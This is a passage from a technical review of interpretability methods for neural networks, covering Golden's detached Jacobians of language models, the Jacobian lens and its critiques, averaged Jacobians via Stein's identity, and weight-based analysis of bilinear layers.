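the covariance of the clean image x given the noisy image y, divided by the noise variance. This matrix is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors, and the denoiser shrinks the image by a separate factor along each. In the simplest Gaussian case, if clean images have variance 9 along some direction and the noise has variance 1, the factor is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If clean images have variance 0.1, the factor is about 0.09. Photographs are not Gaussian, so both the directions and the factors depend on the image.

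In trained networks, Kadkhodaie and colleagues found eigenvectors that oscillate along contours and within uniform regions of the image. They also trained networks on simpler sets of images for which the best denoiser would, at low noise, project onto a known subspace. Using the same analysis, they found that these networks came close to that projection but also kept part of the input along extra oscillating patterns, which made the denoising worse than it could have been.

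These results are the strongest support for decomposing the Jacobian at each input, because the same matrix reproduces the output, predicts the response to small changes in the input, and approximates a quantity with a known statistical meaning. A transformer's Jacobian does not generally have both of the first two properties.

### Freezing the nonlinear terms of a language model

The output of RMSNorm does not depend on the length of its input, so its Jacobian times its input is zero even though the output is nonzero. In a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear functions of x, the Jacobian times x is twice the output. Removing biases is therefore not enough to make J(x)x equal a transformer's output.

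Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, restores the equality by changing how the derivative is taken. He writes each operation as an input-dependent factor times a linear function of the input. The model runs normally, but the differentiation software treats the factor as a constant. Mohan and colleagues had used this technique for the variance in their batch normalization, and Elhage and colleagues had frozen attention weights in small models without MLP layers. Golden applies it to a complete language model:

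| Operation | Held at its value for the input | Allowed to vary |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, x/r | the scale r | x |
| SwiGLU, SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x | the gate SiLU(W_gate x) | W_up x |
| GELU, z times a factor from 0 to 1 | the factor | z |
| Attention, attention weights times W_V x | the attention weights | W_V x |

The result is a detached Jacobian with one matrix J⁺ᵢ for each input token. The model's final vector, from which it predicts the next token, is then

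J⁺₀x₀ + J⁺₁x₁ + … + J⁺ₖxₖ,

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i. Each matrix depends on the whole text but multiplies only its own token's embedding. The method needs linear layers without biases, which many open models have.

Golden tested Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 models, the largest of which was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. The relative reconstruction error was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), reports errors below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output even approximately.

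The equality is an algebraic identity, so the only error is from rounding, and it shrinks as numerical precision increases. The small error confirms that the software froze the right terms. It would be equally small in a randomly initialized transformer, so it is not evidence that the matrices describe something the model has learned.

### Decoding "The bridge out of Marin is the"

Given the sentence "Marin is the county at the northern end of the Golden Gate Bridge", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden took the SVD of each token's detached Jacobian. He compared the right singular vectors with the input embeddings, and multiplied the left ones by the unembedding matrix to score output tokens. The leading left vectors gave possible continuations such as "most" and "one". The right vectors gave words from the prompt, including "bridge" and "Marin", and tokens with no clear connection to it.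 The left and right vectors nearly coincided in the denoisers but differed substantially here. Golden attributes this difference to the task, because a language model maps the words it has received to a different word.

He also computed a detached Jacobian from the input embeddings to each layer's output. The tokens from the early layers were unintelligible. In Gemma 3 4B, whose top prediction is "Golden", the token lists contained "Sonoma" and "Napa" before "Golden" appeared in later layers. A table for a Qwen 3 model, labelled 8B in the first version and 14B in the second, shows words such as "largest", "longest" and "bridge" from about layer 25. Later layers add "coast", "route" and "span", and "only", the predicted word, becomes prominent.

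Golden also applied the method to 100 short phrases, and the results suggested differences between models. Golden reports that Qwen 3 4B's vectors contained related words in other languages, mostly Chinese, for 38 of the phrases. For "The broken", these included the Chinese words for vase, window and bicycle. Llama 3.2 3B's vectors rarely contained related words in other languages. A reader has to judge whether the words form a theme, as with the token lists that Millidge and Black made from weights.

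The spectra were very uneven. Golden measured this using stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which is 1 for a rank-one matrix. Over the 100 phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. He concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation.

A low stable rank doesn't show that a few singular directions determine the output, because the output also depends on how far the input lies along each right singular vector. For example, the matrix diag(10, 1) has a stable rank of 1.01, but at x = (0.01, 1) its output is (0.1, 1), nearly all of which comes from the second direction. Keeping only the first direction would leave (0.1, 0). Supporting the stronger claim would require truncating the detached Jacobians and comparing the resulting predictions with the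 original ones.

Golden also found that the stable rank of the map from the embeddings to a layer's output falls with depth, while the stable rank of individual layers' maps has a peak near the end of the network. Showing that training causes the fall would require a comparison with an untrained model, because the Jacobian spectra of random networks also grow more uneven as layers are added.

### Using a detached Jacobian to steer a model

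Both versions of Golden's paper include a pilot test of whether a detached Jacobian can transfer a concept to another text. He computed the matrices from the embeddings to an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model continues with "Bridge". For a new phrase, he then replaced that layer's output f_L(x_new) with

λ f_L(x_new) + (1 − λ) J⁺_L(x_steer) x_new,

where λ sets the strength of the intervention and the superscript marks the detached Jacobian. The remaining layers ran as usual.

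Qwen 3 8B normally continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of two people beside a building. After the intervention at layer 24 of 36, it described the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco instead. Llama 3.1 8B's output placed a trail called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon, and Gemma 3 12B's output described a fictional Broadway show named after the bridge.

Golden takes this as validation that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations. The examples show that its outputs can carry a concept to later layers, but they are weaker evidence about its input directions. If one singular value dominates, J⁺_L x_new is approximately σ₁(v₁ · x_new)u₁, which always points along the same line. The intervention then resembles ordinary steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a layer, except that the new phrase sets the strength and sign.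 The three examples compare steered with unsteered text, so they do not show whether the full matrix works better than adding u₁ alone.

### Many matrices reproduce the same output

The main weakness of the detached Jacobian is that many other matrices reproduce the same output. In Llama 3.2 3B, an embedding has 3,072 entries, so the matrix for one token has about 9.4 million, but matching the output supplies only 3,072 equations. If J⁺x equals the output, so does (J⁺ + M)x for any matrix M with Mx = 0, and M can change every other singular direction.

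A single gated unit shows how this affects the leading direction. Let f(x) = SiLU(x₁)·x₂, where SiLU(x₁) is x₁ times the sigmoid of x₁. At (2, 1), the output is 1.76. The table compares two detached Jacobians with the ordinary one:

| Held fixed | Resulting row | Row times the input | Predicted change in output when x₁ rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate SiLU(x₁) | (0, 1.76) | 1.76 | 0 |
| x₂ and the sigmoid | (0.88, 0) | 1.76 | 0.088 |
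| Nothing (the Jacobian) | (1.09, 1.76) | 3.94 | 0.109 |

Both detached versions reproduce the output exactly, but their leading input directions are perpendicular. The unit appears to depend only on x₂ when the gate is frozen, and only on x₁ when x₂ and the sigmoid are frozen. The Jacobian's leading direction is 58 degrees from the x₁ axis. The Jacobian doesn't reproduce the output, but it correctly predicts the response to a small step, such as the 0.109 increase in output when x₁ rises from 2 to 2.1.

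Golden's equation for SwiGLU freezes the entire gate. The worked derivation in the later version covers SiLU alone and freezes only the sigmoid. Freezing only the sigmoid in the gated unit would give a Jacobian of (0.88, 1.76), and multiplying it by the input would give 3.52, twice the output. To reconstruct the output exactly, one of the two remaining factors must also be frozen, and either choice works.

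The choice of what to freeze is harder for SwiGLU than for the other operations because W_gate x and W_up x are both linear in x. In x/r, only the numerator is linear, and in attention, W_V x is linear but the softmax weights are not. One can defend freezing the SwiGLU gate because it controls how much passes through, while W_up x supplies the content. Applying this rule to every input allows comparisons between inputs. The detached Jacobian is also useful for describing how the input signal produced the output, given the gates that the input set. But its leading singular vectors depend partly on the rule, and writing the same function differently can lead to a different rule. The detached Jacobian therefore lacks the ordinary Jacobian's advantage of depending only on the function.

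The ambiguity does not arise in a bias-free ReLU network, where exactly one matrix reproduces the output throughout each polytope. Two matrices that agree on every input in an open region must be equal, because those inputs span the whole input space. The function therefore determines Mohan and colleagues' matrices, while Golden's also depend on a choice of which factors to freeze.

Some of the decoded words would also appear with a matrix that contains no information about the model's mechanism. For a single token, the rank-one matrix f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² reproduces the output exactly. Its left singular vector points along the output and would decode to the predicted token and its likeliest alternatives, while its right singular vector points along the input and would decode to the prompt token. For several tokens, the matrices f xᵢᵀ/(‖x₀‖² + … + ‖xₖ‖²) do the same. The detached Jacobian's lower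 singular vectors, such as those that list coasts and routes, are therefore more informative than the appearance of "most" and "bridge". Comparing the Jacobian with this rank-one matrix, in both the decoding and the steering test, would help to separate the effects of the model's mechanism from those that follow from the input and output alone.

### How far one matrix reaches

Mohan and colleagues call their own interpretations "very local", because a small change in the image switches some gates and so changes the matrix. In a bias-free ReLU network, the matrix is still exact throughout the input's polytope, which includes every positive multiple of the input. Golden's matrix has no such region. Changing the gated unit's input from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1) raises the output to 1.87, but the row with its gate frozen at (2, 1) still gives 1.76.

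Golden replies that a language model only receives the embeddings of actual tokens, so there is no obvious need to study the space between them. This is reasonable if the aim is to account for one output. It is weaker for singular vectors, because calling a direction important suggests that the output would change if the input had more or less of that component. The reply also doesn't cover steering or the residual stream, where researchers intervene with arbitrary vectors. The ordinary Jacobian predicts the effects of such interventions only when they are small.

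Another objection is that decomposing the Jacobian separately for every input produces examples without explaining the network. Black and colleagues respond by grouping similar spline codes, and Golden proposes computing the maps for many predictions and looking for patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another option, the Jacobian lens, which averages Jacobians over prompts and positions. Arcadia Science has also applied Golden's approach outside language models, using equivalent linear maps to study models of gene expression and of how genotypes relate to traits.

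A Jacobian's individual singular vectors, like those of a weight matrix, are unstable when their singular values are close. At a stable rank of 1.01, the second singular value is at most a tenth of the first, so small changes in the matrix cannot rotate the first singular vector far. The lower singular values can still be close to each other, so their vectors can be unstable. For the denoisers, Mohan and colleagues avoid much of this problem by interpreting the whole subspace. They found that for the same clean image, the subspace at low noise contained more than 95% of the axes of the subspaces at higher noise levels, so the subspace changed in an orderly way with the noise.

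The full Jacobian between all positions of a 1,000-token text, at the width of Llama 3.2 3B, would have about 9.4 trillion entries and take up roughly 38 terabytes in 32-bit numbers. About half of these entries are zero, because earlier positions don't depend on later ones. Jaca and colleagues describe a full-sequence Jacobian as "memory-prohibitive" and compute exact Jacobians for one sub-block at a time. This makes the calculation manageable, but each spectrum describes only that sub-block, not what later layers do with its output.

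Golden reduces the computation by considering only the final vector at the last position. For an eight-token prompt, the complete set of detached matrices took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. For longer texts, he uses Lanczos iteration, which approximates the largest singular values and their vectors without storing the matrix. It found the top 16 singular vectors in Gemma 3 4B for prompts of up to 100 tokens, and the top one per token for just over 400 tokens on a GPU with 80 gigabytes. With only the top vectors, the reconstruction is no longer exact. Golden also points out that the method needs no training, unlike sparse autoencoders, which need separate training for each model and layer.

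## The case for averaging over inputs

Decomposing the Jacobian at every input produces a separate SVD for each one. A weight matrix has a single SVD, but that SVD leaves out the gates, normalization and later layers. Averaging Jacobians over many inputs gives one matrix, with one SVD, that reflects the gates and scales real data produce. In the ReLU layer with W_in = diag(3, 1), suppose the first neuron is active on 20% of inputs and the second on 80%. The averaged Jacobian is then diag(0.6, 0.8), so the second axis has the larger average gain, although it has the smaller weight. Proponents expect effects peculiar to one text to average out and effects common to many texts to remain.

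### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to language models in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (July 2026). Their Jacobian lens differentiates the final-layer vectors at a position t and at all later positions with respect to the stream vector at layer ℓ and position t. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, write the average as

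J_ℓ = mean over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

*Anthropic's J-lens a research engineer's analysis* explains that the software builds this matrix one row at a time. For row i, it places a gradient of 1 on coordinate i of the final vector at every valid position and propagates it back to layer ℓ. It then averages the results over source positions and prompts. Each prompt needs one backward pass per dimension of the stream, but each pass also yields the same row for the other layers it crosses. For Llama 3.2 3B, the finished matrix would occupy about 38 megabytes, a millionth of the space needed for the full Jacobian of a 1,000-token text.

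To read a stream vector h, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix. For a model with RMSNorm, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the score of token w as

(J_ℓᵀΓu_w) · h / r(J_ℓh),

where u_w is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, Γ holds the learned gains and r is the root mean square. All tokens share the denominator, so their ranking depends only on how far h lies along one fixed direction per token.

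An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix without J_ℓ, which assumes that the stream uses the same coordinates at every layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tuned lens, which trains an affine map for each layer. A trained map can exploit any correlation between h and the output, even one that later layers don't use. The averaged Jacobian captures only the effects of small changes in h.

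Gurnee and colleagues validated the lens by checking its readouts and by intervening on the model. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues describe a test in which the lens showed features of a subject Claude had to concentrate on while solving an unrelated problem. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) notes that the original study used the same token directions for its causal experiments. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and predicts that the lens will be useful but limited in practice.

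Other researchers have also used the token directions to change a model's behaviour. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and mapped it into the coordinates of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B with a rotation fitted on other words. Adding the rotated vector to the image patches of a dog photograph changed the model's answer from "dog" to "elephant". *U-Space* (2026) derived directions for four kinds of uncertainty, and adding the one for ambiguity during a model's reasoning lowered its confidence in the targeted passage.

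The lens works less well in early layers and may work poorly in small models. *U-Space* cites the original study's finding that the lens is most effective after roughly the first third of the network and before the final layers. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the lens performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, and fitting it on more data did not help.

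Blank, Bhatia and Nanda found early-layer J-lens readouts noisy and largely uninterpretable. Their alternative, the R-lens, described in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, changes the derivatives before averaging them. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, it holds the RMSNorm scale and SiLU's sigmoid fixed and halves the gradient through the SwiGLU product. For the gated unit SiLU(x₁)·x₂ at (2, 1), this gives the row (0.44, 0.88), midway between the two detached Jacobians compared earlier, and reproduces the output of 1.76. The R-lens is thus close to an averaged detached Jacobian. Blank and colleagues report that it gives clearer early-layer readouts and shows relevant concepts that the J-lens misses.

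### Stein's identity and the best linear fit

The Jacobian describes small changes, but the lens multiplies J_ℓ by the whole stream vector. Stein's identity, a result from statistics, gives one reason why this might work. For a single input x with density p, integration by parts gives

E[f′(x)] = ∫ f′(x)p(x)dx = −∫ f(x)p′(x)dx,

provided that f(x)p(x) goes to zero far from the origin. If x is normal with mean μ and variance s², then p′(x) = −(x − μ)p(x)/s², so

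E[f′(x)] = E[f(x)(x − μ)]/s² = Cov(f(x), x)/Var(x).

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts f(x) from x. For ReLU and a standard normal input, the slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the average slope is 1/2, and the least-squares slope is also 1/2. With many inputs and outputs, the same argument gives

E[J(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

For Gaussian inputs, the averaged Jacobian is therefore the matrix of the best linear fit.

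Yan and colleagues use this result to interpret the lens as approximating the best linear prediction of the model's future final vectors. They also derive the exact gap between the least-squares matrix and the averaged Jacobian when inputs are not Gaussian. This gap is the average product of the centred output and a term measuring how the slope of the inputs' log density differs from a Gaussian's. They report that in Qwen3-8B both the gap and the error that no linear map can remove shrink in layers closer to the output, which would explain the poor readouts in early layers. But their estimate of the total error adds the squared size of the gap to the squared prediction error, whereas an exact sum would weight the gap by the covariance of the inputs. The agreement they report between theory and measurement is therefore weak support.

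Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer hidden states are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Such outliers can make the average slope differ from the least-squares slope. For example, hard tanh has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 outside. If 99% of inputs are ±0.5 and 1% are ±100, the average slope is 0.99, but the least-squares slope is about 0.012 because the outliers dominate the fit.

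The objection undermines the interpretation of the lens as the best linear predictor, but the averaged Jacobian can still summarize typical responses well. In the hard tanh example, the average slope correctly describes 99% of the inputs, while the least-squares slope describes almost none. Ostrow and colleagues do not measure the gap between the two in a language model.

Even if the hidden states were Gaussian, the averaged Jacobian could still differ from the least-squares slope. Yan and colleagues treat the future vectors as a function of one stream vector h, but those vectors also depend on the vectors at other positions, which correlate with h. Suppose the output is h + z, where z is a value at another position and equals 0.5h plus independent noise. The Jacobian with respect to h is 1 because it holds z fixed, while the least-squares slope on h alone is 1.5. The averaged Jacobian better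 measures the effect of changing h, but the fitted slope better predicts the output. The lens also omits the constant term of the linear fit, which can change the ranking of tokens.

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use the Gaussian assumption to calculate the best linear fit to an MLP layer from its weights and only the mean and covariance of the inputs, without running the network. In a plain layer, Stein's identity reduces the problem to finding each neuron's average slope, which has a simple formula for ReLU and GELU. They also derive fits for gated layers and fits that include quadratic terms.

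Belrose and Rigg tested the approach on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to recognize handwritten MNIST digits. The SVD of the linear fit gave ten directions in the 784-dimensional input space. Removing the top four from every image reduced the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it almost to chance, though people could still read the digits. The leading singular vectors of a data-based linear map thus identified directions the network depended on. This map was not quite an averaged Jacobian, because they modelled each digit class as a separate Gaussian, so the fit also reflects differences between the class averages. They leave transformers to future work.

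### The spectrum of a mean

Singular values are not linear functions of a matrix, so the spectrum of a mean can differ from the spectrum of every matrix in the average. Ostrow and colleagues construct an extreme case. They fix pairs of input and output directions and a steeply decaying list of singular values, and for each matrix they shuffle which value goes with which pair. If the values are 8, 4, 2 and 1, each matrix's largest gain is eight times its smallest. Over many shuffles, however, each pair has an average gain of 3.75, so the mean has a flat spectrum and no preferred direction.

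Averaging can also make a flat spectrum steep. The matrices diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) both have two singular values of 1, but their mean is diag(1, 0). A steep spectrum in an averaged Jacobian therefore doesn't show that the network responds mainly along a few directions at any particular input.

Ostrow and colleagues explain what determines the leading singular value by following one input direction v through the average. They consider the responses to a small step along v in different contexts and at different lags, where the lag is the number of tokens between the step and the response. They show that

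σ₁ = max over unit vectors v of a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

Here a is the average size of the response. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the fraction of a that remains after averaging the response over lags within each context. The context coherence ρ_c is the fraction of this remaining size that is left after also averaging over contexts. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the response to v is a single number. At two successive lags, it is 4 and 2 in one context and 2 and −4 in another. The average size of these four numbers is 3. Averaging over lags gives 3 and −1, which have an average size of 2, so the lag coherence is 2/3. Averaging 3 and −1 gives 1, so the context coherence is 1/2. Multiplying the average size by the two coherences gives 3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1, which is the gain of the averaged matrix along v and a third of the typical response.

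None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions selected by the average can account for an arbitrarily small share of the activation variance. This is consistent with the original study's finding that the lens directions explain at most 10% of that variance.

They tested the factorization on two-layer transformers trained to predict tokens from a process with three hidden variables. Each variable moves around a ring of states. Longer persistence increases the size of the response, faster movement around the ring lowers the lag coherence, and a key token that sometimes reverses the meaning of an observation lowers the context coherence. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. When the key reversed the meaning half the time, an ideal predictor would have a context coherence of zero,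 but the transformers' coherence was much higher. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards processing information the same way across contexts. If language models share this bias, averaging would lose less than the worst case implies, but this evidence all comes from toy models.

### Averaged and individual Jacobians in language models

Ostrow and colleagues also compared individual Jacobians with their mean in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model, they used 96 texts from 16 datasets, including encyclopedia articles in six languages, computer code, poems and recipes. They computed the exact Jacobian from the middle block to the last block one token later at eight positions in each text, which gave 768 matrices per model. They then projected the logarithms of the top 100 singular values onto two dimensions, and did the same for the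 subspaces spanned by the top singular vectors. They interpret the plots as showing that the mean can differ grossly from individual Jacobians in both its spectrum and its singular directions.

The comparison is visual, so it doesn't give the size of the difference. It also covers only responses one token later, while the lens of Gurnee and colleagues includes responses at the same position. At the same position, the residual connection adds an identity matrix to every Jacobian, which averaging leaves unchanged. The mean in their lens may therefore resemble the individual Jacobians more closely than the plots suggest.

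In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) computed an averaged Jacobian for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B from 1,000 prompts of 64 tokens, took its SVD, and found that the singular values decay rapidly. They call the top 1,536 of the 2,304 input directions "live" and the rest "quiet". Keeping only the live part of the activations improved performance on SAEBench, which tests how easily one can detect concepts in activations, while results on another benchmark were more variable. This suggests that the live subspace holds useful information, but it is only modest evidence that individual singular vectors do, because the subspace contains two-thirds of all directions.

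The success of the Jacobian lens doesn't directly support them either. Ostrow and colleagues show that the direction for a token with unembedding vector w is

J_ℓᵀw = σ₁(u₁ · w)v₁ + σ₂(u₂ · w)v₂ + …

Each token direction is a mixture of many right singular vectors, in proportions that depend on the token. A direction can be readable and can steer the model even if none of those vectors has a clear meaning.

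### How the average weights its inputs

A plain average gives large Jacobians more influence than small ones. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of source and target positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. These were mainly pairs of nearby positions, along with pairs that included one of a few positions that influenced, or were influenced by, many others. Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs, using the same 200 texts each time. In the table, the next-token score is the average number of consecutive layers, counting back from the output, at which the lens ranks the true next token first. Concept recall is the number of combinations of layer and position at which an expected intermediate concept appears among the top ten tokens, averaged over six tasks.

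| Pairs used | Next-token score | Concept recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Largest 50% | 0.98 | 18.60 |
| Largest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Largest 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 |
| Largest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| All except same position | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Discarding 80% of the pairs raised concept recall by about 18%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the discarded Jacobians were mostly noise for this purpose, though they tested only one model and describe the work as unfinished. The result also shows that a layer has no single averaged Jacobian, since the matrix and its spectrum depend on which positions the analyst includes.

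The ranking of directions in an averaged Jacobian can depend on whether the derivatives are those of the residual stream or of the token scores. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that the two averages differ because the derivative of the final normalization varies with the context. Suppose the residual-stream Jacobian is diag(1, 0) in a context where the final scale is 1, and diag(0, 4) in a context where it is 10. The average is diag(0.5, 2), which ranks the second axis first. Dividing each Jacobian by its scale before averaging gives diag(0.5, 0.2), which ranks the first axis first.

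### Responses that cancel

If an averaged Jacobian has a singular value σ with input direction v, the average size of the response to a unit step along v is at least σ, because the average of a set of vectors cannot be longer than their average length. But a large σ does not show that the network responds strongly along v in many contexts. A response of size 100 in 1% of contexts and 0 in the rest gives the same averaged gain as a response of size 1 in every context. The leading directions are therefore only candidates for consistent behavior, and an analyst has to check the responses in individual contexts.

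A small singular value of the averaged Jacobian is less informative, because the network may hardly respond in that direction or may respond strongly in ways that cancel. The layer that computes |x| has a Jacobian of 1 or −1, which averages to 0 over inputs spread symmetrically around zero. Averaging also shrinks responses whose output direction changes with context. If a step along v produces a response of size 1 in one of 100 perpendicular directions, depending on the context, the averaged Jacobian has a gain of only 0.1 along v. Context-dependent computations are important in language models, but an averaged spectrum can rank them last. Noroozi and colleagues therefore caution that their quiet directions may still matter in some contexts.

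Other averages preserve some of what cancels in a plain average. Ostrow and colleagues propose multiplying the responses at successive lags by a rotating factor before averaging, which brings out responses that alternate from token to token. A quadratic fit like the one Belrose and Rigg derive would capture much of the absolute-value layer. For standard normal inputs, the best linear fit to |x| has slope zero, but a constant plus a multiple of x² explains 88% of the variance.

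Averaging JᵀJ instead of J, as in the average gradient outer product of the neural feature ansatz, prevents cancellation between inputs because squared responses add up. For |x|, the average is 1. *JLD* (2026) uses this kind of average to measure how different two images are to a vision model. From 100 unlabelled images, it finds the 64 directions in an early layer that most affect the output. Across 153 image distortions with equal pixel error, the size of the layer's change within these directions ranked the distortions by their effect on the output far more accurately than the size of the layer's whole change. Because JᵀJ contains no output directions, its average shows how strongly the network responds to a direction but not what the response is.

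## The case for analysing weights and gates together

A layer's weights and its gating rule are both fixed, and together they determine its output at every input. In the absolute-value layer, the product W_out W_in is 0, and so is the Jacobian averaged over symmetric inputs. But an analyst who reads the two neurons' weights together with the ReLU can see that the layer computes |x|. Researchers who take this view decompose the whole gated layer instead of a single weight matrix, the Jacobian at one input, or an averaged Jacobian. Their approach is exact only when the gating rule is simple enough to handle algebraically.

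### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the activation function. It computes

f(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)),

where P maps the hidden neurons back to the residual stream. Without SiLU, the SwiGLU Jacobian reduces to

J(x) = P[diag(Vx)W + diag(Wx)V].

Every entry of J(x) is linear in x, so J(x + y) = J(x) + J(y). One fixed third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers, therefore gives the Jacobian at every input. Averaging the Jacobian over inputs loses a great deal of information, because the result is just the Jacobian at the average input. If the inputs have mean zero, the averaged Jacobian is zero.

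Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, decompose the tensor for one output direction u at a time. The layer's output along u is xᵀQx, where Q is a weighted sum of the matrices wₐvₐᵀ over all neurons a. Here wₐ and vₐ are the neuron's rows of W and V, written as columns, and the weight is the neuron's effect along u. Only the symmetric part of Q affects the output, so we can take Q to be symmetric. It then has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and

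output along u = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

gradient of that output = 2λ₁(e₁ · x)e₁ + 2λ₂(e₂ · x)e₂ + …

The eigenvectors and eigenvalues are the same for every input. The input affects the gradient only through how far it lies along each eigenvector.

For a single neuron that computes x₁x₂, W selects x₁ and V selects x₂. Q has eigenvalue 1/2 along (1, 1) and −1/2 along (1, −1). Neither direction is a singular vector of W or V with a nonzero singular value. The Jacobian is (x₂, x₁), so it is (1, 3) at the input (3, 1) and (3, 1) at the input (1, 3). Its leading direction changes with the input, but the same eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Q determine it at every input.

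Q also doesn't depend on how training divided the function between W and V. For example, multiplying a row of W by 10 and dividing the matching row of V by 10 changes both weight spectra but not Q. If no output direction is an obvious starting point, the analyst can flatten the tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then take its SVD. In a network that Pearce and colleagues trained on MNIST digits, the leading output direction roughly separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5.

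### What the eigenvectors found

In the MNIST networks, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. The leading eigenvectors for the digit 5 responded to its top stroke at slightly different positions and to its bottom segment. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit preserved almost all the accuracy, and the top eigenvectors of networks trained from different seeds had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

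Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear network on a task with a known answer, which was to label an image "true" if it resembles a hidden target image or the target's negative. The decomposition gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector e matched the target. One term covers both cases because (e · x)² is the same for an image x and its negative. To test whether the eigenvectors affect behaviour, they used the digit networks' weights to calculate patterns that should make any image look like a chosen digit. Adding these patterns to test images reduced accuracy much more than adding randomly scrambled versions.

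For language, Pearce and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter transformer with bilinear layers on short children's stories, and took input and output directions from sparse autoencoders. One output feature becomes active after words like "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". It activates only when the input contains both a negation and a negative sentiment, so it behaves like a product x₁x₂, and its Q has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive one dominates. On inputs where the output feature was active, an approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.76 with its activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

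They then looked at features more broadly in this model and two larger ones, the largest with 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough to give a correlation above 0.75, again counting only inputs where the feature was active. The correlation depends heavily on the autoencoder that supplies the output directions. In one layer, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The decomposition uses no data, but in a deep model researchers apply it to directions learned from data.

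### The cost of a bilinear model

Most current models don't have bilinear layers, so this analysis requires training or converting a model. Pearce and colleagues compared the losses of six-layer transformers trained on the same stories. ReGLU is a gated layer that uses ReLU in place of SiLU.

| Held equal | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
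| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data, but the bilinear layer is faster to compute, so the two models performed almost equally well when trained for the same amount of time. Both models are very small, so the comparison does not show how much a large model would lose by using bilinear layers.

A trained model can also be converted to use linear gates. Replacing the sigmoid of z in SiLU with the sigmoid of βz, then lowering β from 1 to 0, turns the sigmoid into the constant 1/2 and makes the gate linear. Pearce and colleagues did this to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, while fine-tuning it on 400 million tokens. The final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for the same fine-tuning without the conversion. As with removing LayerNorm, findings about the converted model may not hold for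 the original.

Even in a bilinear model, the exact description covers only one layer at a time. Each layer's output is quadratic in its input, so two layers give a polynomial of degree 4, and twelve give one of degree 4,096, before counting attention. Few researchers have taken up the approach. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses only three substantive works on interpretability and ranks interpretability as the least developed use of tensors in language models after tokenization.

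### Six classes of gated neurons

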